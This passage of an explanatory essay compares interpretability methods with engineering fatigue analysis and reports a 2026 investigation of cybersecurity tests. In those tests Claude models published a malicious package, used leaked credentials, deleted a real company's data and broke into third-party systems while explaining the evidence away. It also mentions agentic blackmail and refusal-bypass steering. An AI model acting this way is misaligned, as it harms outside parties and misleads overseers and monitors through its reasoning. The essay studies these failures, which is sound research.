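The prediction covered new steering strengths, but the model and the type of question stayed the same. The law describes averages over many prompts, and it stopped holding at high strengths. The usable range was −3 to 3 for some personas and only −1.5 to 1.5 for others. In Phi-4-mini-instruct, another small model, steering had no clear effect. The behaviour was also very simple. Answering "yes" to a psychopathic statement is not a psychopathic act, and an agent can choose among far more actions than the two answers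 available here.

A developer also needs an earlier threshold than the crossover point, because half the answers are bad there and most companies would want to act long before that. In the worked example, the rate of bad answers passes 1% after only two examples. A limit for serious misbehaviour might be one run in 100,000. At rates that low, a small error in the fitted constants matters a great deal, and researchers have few failures to check the fit against. Engineers can set a threshold more easily because a critical crack length corresponds to a physical event.

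### Whether the units carry over

A steering strength of 10 has no fixed meaning, whereas a given ΔK means the same thing in a test plate and in a wing. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured full dose-response curves for refusal in several models, both in ordinary chat and when the same model worked as an agent with tools. The table gives the strength that produced half the maximum effect in each setting. "Induce" means steering towards refusal and "bypass" means steering away from it.

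| Model | Steering | In chat | As an agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |

Gemma's numbers are huge because of the scale of its activations. Taking the ratio of each model's agent and chat figures removes that problem, but the ratios still differ. Compared with chat, Llama needed about a fifth more steering as an agent, while Qwen2.5-7B needed about a third less for one purpose and almost two-thirds less for the other. Differences in activation size did not explain these shifts. A formula Pinto had registered for predicting them failed on new cases.

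Testing at a single dose would have missed most of this. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards refusal had ten times as much effect in the agent as in chat at one dose, but less effect in the agent than in chat at another. In earlier studies that measured the ratio of these effects at one dose, whether a model was called an "amplifier" or an "attenuator" depended mostly on the dose used. Paris and Erdogan made nearly the same criticism of crack tests.

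So a developer can't yet calibrate a driver in chat and use the result for an agent. The same law might hold in both settings with different constants, as the Paris law does for different metals. But engineers have measured the Paris law's constants, C and m, for the alloys they use, whereas a model's constants might change whenever a developer gives it new tools.

### Steering outside the natural range

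A dose-response curve also describes how a model behaves when researchers steer it, which may differ from how it behaves when it misbehaves by itself. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that at extreme steering strengths a transformer's output depends only on the steering direction and not on the prompt. The usable range of strengths can be narrow. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes sparse-autoencoder features for which weak steering did almost nothing and strong steering produced repetitive nonsense. The strength at which this happened varied so much between features that the researchers had to calibrate each one separately.

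In one of Pinto's cases, the breakdown could easily have been mistaken for a discovery. When OLMo-2-7B worked as an agent, the effect of steering rose almost to its maximum at a strength of 30 and vanished at 43, because the output was no longer coherent. A curve fitted through all the points implied the largest positive shift between chat and agent in the study, but Pinto excluded this result.

Moderate steering can mislead in less visible ways. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies activations that correspond to a model's predictions of random numbers. The researchers tried to move the centre of the predictions from 300 to 500 by pushing the model's activations in a straight line towards those for 700. The centre moved as intended, but the predictions became far too spread out. The natural activations lie along a curve, and the straight line had left it. Steering along the curve kept the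 right spread.

Leaving the natural range can also activate parts of the network that are inactive in normal use, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls hidden pathways. If one of these pathways produces the misbehaviour during steering, then steering has caused the anomaly in a different way from how it actually happens. De Havilland's overloaded test cabin was a poor guide to the Comet fleet for a similar reason.

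The best protection is the check Anthropic made on Mythos Preview, which compared the steering results with unsteered sessions. A stricter version would sort unsteered runs by the level of the driver and see whether the rate of misbehaviour follows the curve. For rare anomalies this takes a very large number of runs, but developers of popular models have them.

### Wear and design faults

The comparison with fatigue faces a more basic objection. A crack grows with use, so engineers can ask how long a part will last. But a deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed, so further use brings it no closer to failure.

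Many anomalies do look more like design faults, in that the fault is already in the model and the right prompt triggers it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) attributes blackmail by Claude models acting as agents to behaviour they learned in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training did not suppress enough. Many of the overly aggressive actions described in the Mythos Preview system card were also present before that model's later training.

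With a fault of this kind, failures still pile up as people use the model more. If the chance of misbehaviour is p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure reaches 63% after a million runs. Each run is still only as risky as the first, unlike with a part that wears out. After n runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, but only if future prompts resemble past ones. So 300,000 clean runs are compatible with one failure in 100,000, which is ten a day for a model that handles a million runs daily.

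The objection rules out calculating remaining life, but most of a failure physics would still be possible. The joint in Challenger's booster also had a design fault, but temperature was a measurable driver of the damage. NASA could have used a curve of damage against temperature to decide which launches to postpone. The equivalent for a model would be a measurement that separates dangerous runs from safe ones.

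Within a single run, however, some things do accumulate. The context grows, and the N in Bigelow's law works rather like a count of load cycles. Each additional example moves the model closer to the crossover, although each has less effect than the last, whereas a crack grows faster over time. Something similar may happen in agents. In the session with the missing credentials, a feature for persisting after failure became active after each error, and a feature for discovering a reward grew stronger as the model made partial progress. Reminders to follow the rules can also lose their effect as a run continues. One session is weak evidence, but developers could measure such features across thousands of long runs and see whether they predict a dangerous step. Developers can also clear the context by starting a new conversation, which gives them a way to reset the accumulation that engineers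 don't have with a crack.

Training, the other source of change, affects both the driver and the law that relates it to behaviour. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features on Mythos Preview's behaviour often changed during later training, much as corrosion can alter the constants in the Paris law while a crack is growing. A calibration may therefore not hold after further training, and developers would have to repeat the dose-response tests on each new version. Anthropic also found no clear relation between how strongly a feature affected behaviour and how much its activity had shifted. In several cases, a simple text search of the training data explained a bad habit better than any internal measurement.

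## Whether explanations account for errors and predict new cases

Engineers trust a fatigue law only for the materials and loads they have tested it on. Explanations of AI models also have a tested range, and researchers often test a circuit on a task that the model nearly always gets right. A developer investigating an anomaly needs an explanation that covers the cases the model gets wrong and prompts that nobody has tried.

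### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

One of the best-known circuits in a language model picks the indirect object of a sentence. Given "Sara and Courtney went to the park, and Courtney gave a bone to", the model should continue with "Sara", the name that has appeared only once. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs this indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Some of the heads copy names from the prompt into the output, and others stop those heads from copying the repeated name.

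*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this circuit and three found by automated methods also make the same mistakes as GPT-2, which chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The researchers ran each circuit with mean ablation, which replaces the activity outside the circuit with an average over other prompts, and compared the circuit's choices with GPT-2's.

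| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement when GPT-2 is right | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Faithfulness here compares how strongly the circuit and the full model favour the correct name on average, with a score of 1 meaning they favour it equally. Two of the circuits score well above 1, so they favour the correct name more strongly than GPT-2 does, which is a fault in an explanation of GPT-2. Because there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that fails to reproduce one of GPT-2's errors gives the right answer instead.

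Average scores hide this because the errors are so rare. In a separate test of 26,000 prompts, GPT-2 made 225 errors. The hand-built circuit agreed with it on 99.34% of the correct answers and 14.22% of the errors, which gives an overall agreement of

$$\frac{25{,}775 \times 0.9934 + 225 \times 0.1422}{26{,}000} \approx 98.6\%$$

The circuit would still have agreed with GPT-2 98.5% of the time if it had reproduced none of GPT-2's errors. Always picking the name that appears once, which requires no knowledge of GPT-2's internals, would have agreed with GPT-2 99.1% of the time, more often than the circuit did.

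### Settings where the gap shrank

The gap depends on the task and on how researchers run the circuit. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from a similar prompt containing three different names, the EAP-IG circuit's error agreement rose to 51.4%. The hand-built circuit's error agreement reached 40.6%, though its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%.

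On another task, predicting the next argument name in a description of a Python function, the same change shrank a hand-built circuit's gap in agreement between correct answers and errors from 41 points to 8. This was not an improvement, because agreement on correct answers fell from 77% to 47%, leaving the circuit a poor account of both correct answers and errors. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit for the same task had similar agreement on both, with 69.4% on errors and 65.6% on correct answers.

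Part of the gap probably arises because a model's errors tend to be cases where it barely preferred one answer, and a small disturbance can tip those either way. Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. For a Llama model on hard school science questions, a circuit with 2% of the model's connections reproduced 54.9% of the errors, compared with 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, so the gap reversed. But the gap persisted in every test of the indirect-object task and in some of the other tests.

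The rarity of errors does not fully explain why the automated methods miss them. Google's Gemma-2 got 38% of the hard science questions wrong in the set used to find its circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of its connections reproduced 80.3% of the correct choices and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. On the indirect-object task, giving errors half the total weight in the search raised ACDC's agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered its agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

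### What the hand-built circuit was missing

Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads missing from the hand-built circuit that, if restored, would make it repeat GPT-2's errors. They restored 63 combinations of a head and a position in the prompt. On the 26,000 test prompts, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised error agreement to 41.3% at most. Biasing the circuit towards the repeated name raised it to only 20.4%, so the restored heads did more than make the circuit worse at the task. The improvement is hard to see in overall agreement, which rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%.

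The restored heads also pointed to the object being handed over as a cause of errors. The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original missed. In 107 of these, the circuit chose the correct name once the researchers replaced the information the restored heads had taken from the object, such as the bone, with information from the word "snack". The object should not affect who receives it, but in GPT-2 it apparently does, partly by interfering with the heads that suppress the repeated name. Someone relying on the original circuit would have had little reason to vary the object when looking for errors.

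The researchers don't know which property of the object matters. The extended circuit still misses 56 of the 225 errors, and they studied only one circuit for one task. Even so, a circuit can accurately describe how a model succeeds but explain little about how it fails. Thiokol's erosion limit had the same weakness, because it described rings that had sealed.

### Many circuits for one task

Even if a circuit reproduced every error, a quite different circuit might do so too. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a circuit in GPT-2 that did the indirect-object task perfectly, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The second circuit also did the task perfectly. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and shared 96. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46.

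They repeated the search until they had 20 circuits, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Together, the circuits used 7,382 connections, but only 11 appeared in all 20. Even without the penalty, the circuits from 20 searches with different random starting points shared only 20 connections. Chen and colleagues found similarly low overlaps on other standard tasks. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many real and causally relevant ways of doing the task, and that researchers should stop calling it "the mechanism".

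In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues had already shown this for networks small enough for them to check every possible explanation. They trained tiny networks on logical functions and always found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour. A single circuit could also have several interpretations, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

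GPT-2 may not have 20 separate mechanisms for choosing a name. Chen and colleagues ran their circuits with every other connection set to zero, which is far from the model's normal state, so the connections that can do the task under those conditions may not be the ones that do it in the intact model. Getting the right answer is also an easy requirement when there are only two names. In one experiment, they used Edge Pruning to look for circuits that only had to choose correctly, and the least similar pair shared 6% of their combined connections. When they required the circuits to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word, the figure rose to 34%.

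A stricter test rules out some of the candidate explanations, but far from all, much as a wider range of data separated the rival laws of crack growth. One way to widen the range here is to check whether an explanation also reproduces the model's errors.

Repeated searches do sometimes find nearly the same circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the circuit that distinguishes living things from objects, and three searches with different random seeds and examples found circuits that shared at least 80% of their connections. In GPT-2, removing the 20 most important connections cut accuracy to 2%, whereas removing the most damaging alternative group of 20 left it at 87%. This is good evidence that those 20 matter, but it doesn't rule out other circuits that would work, because none of the searches had to avoid the connections that earlier ones had found.

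A feature can also have a convincing label when the model has learned nothing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with others trained on a copy with random parameters. Automatic tests sometimes rated features from the random copy as highly interpretable, even though retraining the autoencoders did not reproduce them.

### What follows when several circuits fit

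How much this matters depends on what a developer wants to do, and for steering it may hardly matter. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering directions from circuits of sparse-autoencoder features, then repeats the process with different examples. The circuits' connections overlapped by only 58% to 77%, but the resulting directions were nearly the same, and so were the reductions in toxic and sycophantic answers. Because the method averages over many features, it makes little difference exactly which ones the circuit includes.

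Chen and colleagues found a chain of three connections that can do the indirect-object task on its own with 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of the three from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cuts it to about 31%. A developer who tested the three separately would have concluded that none of them was important. Similarly, a developer who disabled one circuit for a harmful behaviour could leave another that produces the same behaviour.

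If rival explanations predict the same results in new cases, a developer can use any of them for prediction; otherwise, testing them on new cases is the way to choose. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of gender errors in machine translation, which might occur because the model uses a person's profession as a stand-in for gender or because it represents gender directly. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, so only testing their different predictions on unfamiliar sentences can show which one a developer should act on.

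### Predicting errors on unfamiliar prompts

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing a mechanism helps predict when a model will be wrong. One of its tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had proposed that language models do this by comparing the price with each limit, and Huang and colleagues located those comparisons in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they made changes that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%.

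To predict which answers would be wrong, researchers took the part of the activations that should hold a comparison on the new prompt and inserted it into prompts the model had already answered correctly. If the answers to those prompts changed as the mechanism implied, the model had probably made the comparison properly on the new prompt; otherwise, it had probably made an error.

Each method's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. With the lira sign, the transplant method scored 0.86. An ordinary probe on the last word of the prompt fell from 0.96 on familiar prompts to 0.63, and the model's own confidence did no better. Across five tasks with two changes each, the transplant method scored highest in eight of the ten cases.

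This is some of the strongest evidence that mechanisms help with prediction. The probe had learned from activity that happened to accompany correct answers in dollars, and a correlation like that can fail when conditions change. The method did less well where researchers knew less about the mechanism. They had only a sketchy one for familiar multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to algebra, and there the method did slightly worse than the model's confidence.

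Huang and colleagues check whether the mechanism for success is working, and if it isn't, they expect a mistake without knowing which one. This doesn't require explaining the failure, so their results are consistent with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose circuits for success left out most of the failures. The check applies to a prompt that has already arrived, so a developer could use it to flag doubtful answers, but not to work out next month's error rate.

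Predictions have much more room for improvement on harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem would still solve altered versions of it. In the team's trials, a simple probe was right about 58% of the time (±7.5 points) and a method based on the model's confidence about 69% (±10 points), compared with 50% for guessing. Given its margin of error, the probe may be barely better than guessing.

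### Predicting from patterns that aren't causes

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict which rule a model would follow on inputs unlike any in its training. They wanted something like the tolerances of a well-understood instrument. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. A model could get every training example right by checking either that the string had as many opening as closing brackets or that the brackets nested properly. The training data contained no strings for which the two rules give different answers, such as ")(".

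All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on the familiar kind of string, so ordinary testing could not tell them apart. On the new kind, some counted brackets and some checked nesting. A few single-layer models instead went by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They could not have been relying on that rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on data like their training data. An anomaly of this kind would not show up until the inputs changed.

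In some models, certain attention heads responded to the places where a string broke the nesting rule. The researchers could detect this response using only familiar strings, and it predicted which models would apply the nesting rule to new ones. They then ablated the attention patterns to test whether these heads caused the behaviour. This made the models worse at applying the rule for one type of head, as expected, but better for the other, much more common type. The more common heads therefore hindered the rule's use, even though their presence reliably predicted it.

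Li and colleagues argue from this that researchers should value prediction for its own sake, whether or not they have found the cause. But like Craver's barometer, a predictive sign may fail when conditions change. Li and colleagues did test their signs on changed inputs, and they found a comparable pattern in 79 small language models trained to form English questions. However, they judged each sign against a population of similarly trained models. A developer usually has one large model, and Li and colleagues expect the approach to be harder in that case.

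Their ablations cut accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed accuracy on new strings a great deal, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Even a causal test such as ablation, when run on ordinary prompts, may therefore reveal little about what a component does on the unusual prompts where anomalies occur.

### A web agent that chooses actions that don't exist

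*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applied the standard tools to a more realistic failure. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carried out tasks on live websites, such as finding a particular used car. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinated, meaning they were not on the list. Often the model tried to use a search box on a page that didn't have one.

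A probe could partly predict this before the model had written a word, with an AUC of 0.80. Steering along a probe's direction corrected as many as 85% of the hallucinated actions and turned 7% of the valid ones into hallucinations. If those rates held for 1,000 actions, of which 326 would otherwise be hallucinated, the number of errors would fall to

$$326 \times 0.15 + 674 \times 0.07 \approx 49 + 47 = 96$$

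Steering is a useful remedy that can be applied without a full explanation. But about half of the remaining errors would be new ones caused by the steering. By the same arithmetic, steering would add more errors than it fixed on any website where the model hallucinated less than about 7.6% of the time. Any action on the list also counts as valid, whether or not it helps with the task.

Attempts to find the responsible components were much less successful. Earlier research had attributed some hallucinations to MLPs that outweigh the attention heads, so Aghzal and colleagues strengthened various heads and weakened various MLPs. The best combination fixed 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones, which would leave 313 errors in 1,000 actions. Another combination fixed 5.9% and broke 27.6%. Disrupting a single component could make the model fail, but the model then produced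 gibberish rather than the plausible but nonexistent search boxes seen in the real anomaly.

When the researchers decoded the model's intermediate layers into words, the hallucinating runs settled on generic labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". The model seems to choose a type of action without tying it to the page. But the researchers could not predict which pages would cause this. Scrambling the list of actions disrupted some correct choices, but in about half of the valid steps the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its history. Removing the chosen action from the list, which should have caused a hallucination, did so only 38% of the time.

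The effect of steering depended on how the prompt listed the available actions. The original list was in JSON, a format for structured data. When Aghzal and colleagues put the same actions in a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. A developer who made this change for tidiness would have weakened the remedy, and could not have predicted this from the partial explanation.

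### Whether findings survive retraining

Retraining a model is, in engineering terms, changing the material, so earlier measurements may not apply. Statisticians have worked out the conditions under which a causal finding from one setting holds in another, a property they call transportability. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that interpretability research has largely not adopted these tools, so the evidence on whether findings carry over comes mostly from testing them in new settings.

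General algorithms seem to last better than the components that carry them out. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracks circuits through training and reports that, for the indirect-object task, the overall algorithm stayed the same while individual components changed, sometimes substantially and late in training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that attention heads that look back one token appear at about the same stage of training in small models with different random starting points. A developer could reasonably expect a familiar mechanism to exist somewhere in the next version of a model, but would have to find it again.

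Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether probes still work after a developer updates the model without updating the probes. Duan trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and prompts the model should refuse. After quantization, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save money, only 1% to 3% of probes lost at least 0.05 in AUC. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% lost that much, and about one in seven became too inaccurate to use.

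Across all the updates, 57% of the tests of personal-information probes showed a large drop, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. The refusal probes held up well even when the fine-tuning concerned refusals, so a developer can't judge whether a probe still works just by whether the new training was on the same topic.

In most cases the information was still in the model but had moved to a different direction. Duan repaired the probes in all 111 cases that needed it by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which required no new labelled examples. He recommends that developers recheck their probes after any fine-tuning. Rechecking costs much less than the Air Force's cold tests of the F-111 and serves a similar purpose.

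Directions can carry over between unrelated models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) translated a refusal direction from one model into another's activation space. To do this, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map between the activations. They tried the method on pairs drawn from 11 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

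The result depended on the prompts Armstrong and colleagues used to fit the map. With ordinary questions, the translated direction had 54% of the effect of the target model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests raised this to 102%. With only school arithmetic problems, it was 2%. Similarly, a direction for recognising correct answers transferred poorly when the map was fitted on questions without candidate answers. The map works where its data cover the kind of activity in question, and Armstrong and colleagues derived a score that estimates this coverage without labels. This resembles an engineer's tested range, because it gives some warning of where a result will stop holding.

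They also transferred directions between four base models, which had only been pretrained, and models further trained to follow instructions. When the map included suitable prompts, the directions for truthful answers and for sentiment kept 93% to 101% of their effect. A direction for answering science questions kept 61% to 92%. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to reuse a finding after retraining. But refusal, correctness and sentiment are broad traits that most chatbots share, and a peculiar anomaly in one model may have no counterpart in another.

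The steering strength did not transfer between models as the direction did. Armstrong and colleagues compared refusal directions at a strength they chose separately for each target model. Of five settings, they usually chose the lowest at which the target model's own direction made it refuse half of a set of harmless requests. The chosen strengths ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 times the typical size of each model's activations. A developer could therefore reuse an old model's direction in a new model, but would have to measure the right strength again.

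## An investigation of real incidents in 2026

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the misbehaviour and could repeat it at will. In July 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, an anomaly the company had not arranged. It published an explanation on 30 July and withdrew the central part on 9 September, after a much longer investigation.

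The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target and deleted some of that company's data. An internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 each broke into an unrelated third party's system.

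### The explanation of 30 July

The July report covered the first three incidents (Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 one in August) and treated them as mainly operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. If so, the main remedy was to seal the test environment properly.

The evidence for this belief was that Mythos 5 had regularly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Interpretability played no part in the July explanation, so the explanation's failure doesn't count against interpretability. An earlier interpretability result might have made Anthropic hesitate. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had reported signs that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. Like the bladder effect, the July explanation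 was accepted before anyone had tested it against a rival explanation.

By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming the incidents on the models' behaviour as well as the configuration error (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It had not yet determined whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the internet was real. On 9 September, Anthropic conceded that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

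The new diagnosis was biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning meant interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness meant tending to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The July explanation was still right about the configuration error, and Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened without that error.

### Whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet

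If Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it mistook them for simulated ones, good evidence that they were real should have stopped it. If it was interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue, more evidence should have made little difference.

Anthropic first tested whether the model could recognise the evidence. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the system as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated 72% as part of the simulation, and in the other 27% it did not address whether the system was real.

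This comparison makes the model look worse than it should, because the copies were asked a direct question and had not been told that the internet was unavailable. A sensible person who had been told this by the organisers would also have discounted some of the signs that it was real. But some of the model's interpretations are hard to defend. It wrote that the bot protection on a registration page "smells like the REAL internet", yet by its next action it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

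Anthropic also stopped the record at many points, inserted a question and let the model answer. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. This fell to about 15% over the next couple of hundred actions and was near zero by the time it published. Throughout this period, it was collecting more evidence that it was on the real internet.

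The answers also depended on factors unrelated to the evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

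Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. The model may also have had no settled belief and given whatever answer suited the question. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Whether or not the model held one, a developer who wants to predict an attack needs to know what changes the model's actions, and its answers can't establish that.

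### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Resampling can test how earlier text affects a model's action. Researchers cut the record off at a chosen point, edit what came before, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it still takes the action. The method resembles steering, but researchers edit the text the model reads rather than its activations.

Anthropic did this at two points early in the Mythos 5 incident, adding signs that the internet was either real or simulated. At the later point, the model was about to commit itself to publishing the package. With signs that the internet was real, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11% without them. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, much the same as without the signs. In one run it wrote that this looked like the real package index or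 a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

The signs changed what the model wrote about its situation but did not significantly change what it did, which is the best evidence against the July explanation.

A plain statement worked much better. When the researchers added a line to a tool's output saying that the host was on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the package by the original route. In 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so instead. The July explanation was therefore partly true, because a model wholly indifferent to real harm would have had no reason to change its behavior. The line may also have worked more as a warning than as evidence, since it answered the question the model had been dismissing.

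Resampling has its own weaknesses. The model continues from a record that already contains its own misconduct, which may encourage more. Another Claude model had to invent the tools' responses when a run continued for several turns, and language models graded most of the results. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single rate, because a badly calibrated grader should affect both conditions similarly.

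### How quickly a reminder wears off

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how long before a harmful action the message appeared.

| Model turns between reminder and action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
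| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely showed the same pattern. This is the investigation's closest equivalent to a dose-response curve, because it relates a measurable quantity to how often the misbehaviour continues. However, the quantity is outside the model, and Anthropic measured it over only a few turns, while the Mythos 5 incident lasted nearly 1,900 actions.

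A little arithmetic shows why that range is too short. Leaving aside the case with no turns in between, both of these formulas reproduce the measured percentages for n turns:

$$55\,n^{-0.29} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 35 + 20\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

Both predict that the model would stop in 55%, 45% and 40% of runs when the reminder is one, two and three turns back. At 100 turns, the first predicts about 14% and the second 35%. The reminder eventually becomes useless under the first, but permanently keeps about a third of its effect under the second. As with the early laws of crack growth, only tests over a much wider range could decide between them.

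### What the T-lens and the NLA showed

Anthropic then searched the model's activations for signs of uncertainty that did not appear in its written output. It used an NLA, which turns activations into written descriptions, and a template lens, or T-lens. The T-lens measures how strongly an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of texts. An activation like those that usually precede "perhaps" may indicate uncertainty even if the model then writes something confident.

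The T-lens picked up words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, although the model had written no such word. The rate in matched control sentences was 8.2%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the control rate would account for about seven in ten of these readings.

Of 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had NLA descriptions indicating that it was real. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, but according to the NLA description, a real one had loaded. The researchers counted only cases where the surrounding text did not raise the question of whether the environment was real, because the NLA could have picked up the idea from that text.

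Even so, the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the NLA would describe a simulated system as real. NLAs often get details wrong, and "real" is ambiguous. A description of a real checkout page might mean only that the page had loaded properly instead of showing an error message.

The researchers also applied the NLA to the model's answers to their questions. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 reported that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) showed a stable sign of rationalisation, meaning that at least ten tokens had such a sign in at least three of five NLA readings. One description was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this could simply be an accurate summary of the text, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued the task.

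A comparison with the internal research model partly addresses this objection. That model was asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, and 225 of its 300 answers were no. In 210 of those 225 it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated, and 10 of the 210 showed a stable sign of rationalisation. The researchers found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But the sign was so rare that, if the comparison used only the 15 remaining answers, there would be a nearly even chance of finding none if the underlying rate were the same.

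In the research model's original run, the NLA consistently indicated rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. The tools found no other evidence in that run that the model was hiding doubts.

Anthropic said the Mythos 5 results were inconclusive by themselves and only weakly suggested that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It cautioned that NLAs can confabulate and that the T-lens produces only scores for single words. More generally, it trusted the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It was less sure of resampling and interpretability, which are sensitive to details of their setup and leave more room for interpretation.

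That ranking is understandable but a little awkward here, because reading the chain of thought had produced the July mistake and resampling did the most to correct it. The chain of thought also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, a language model that reviews records after the event. On the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1% of the actions when the reasoning was included and about 50% when it was removed.

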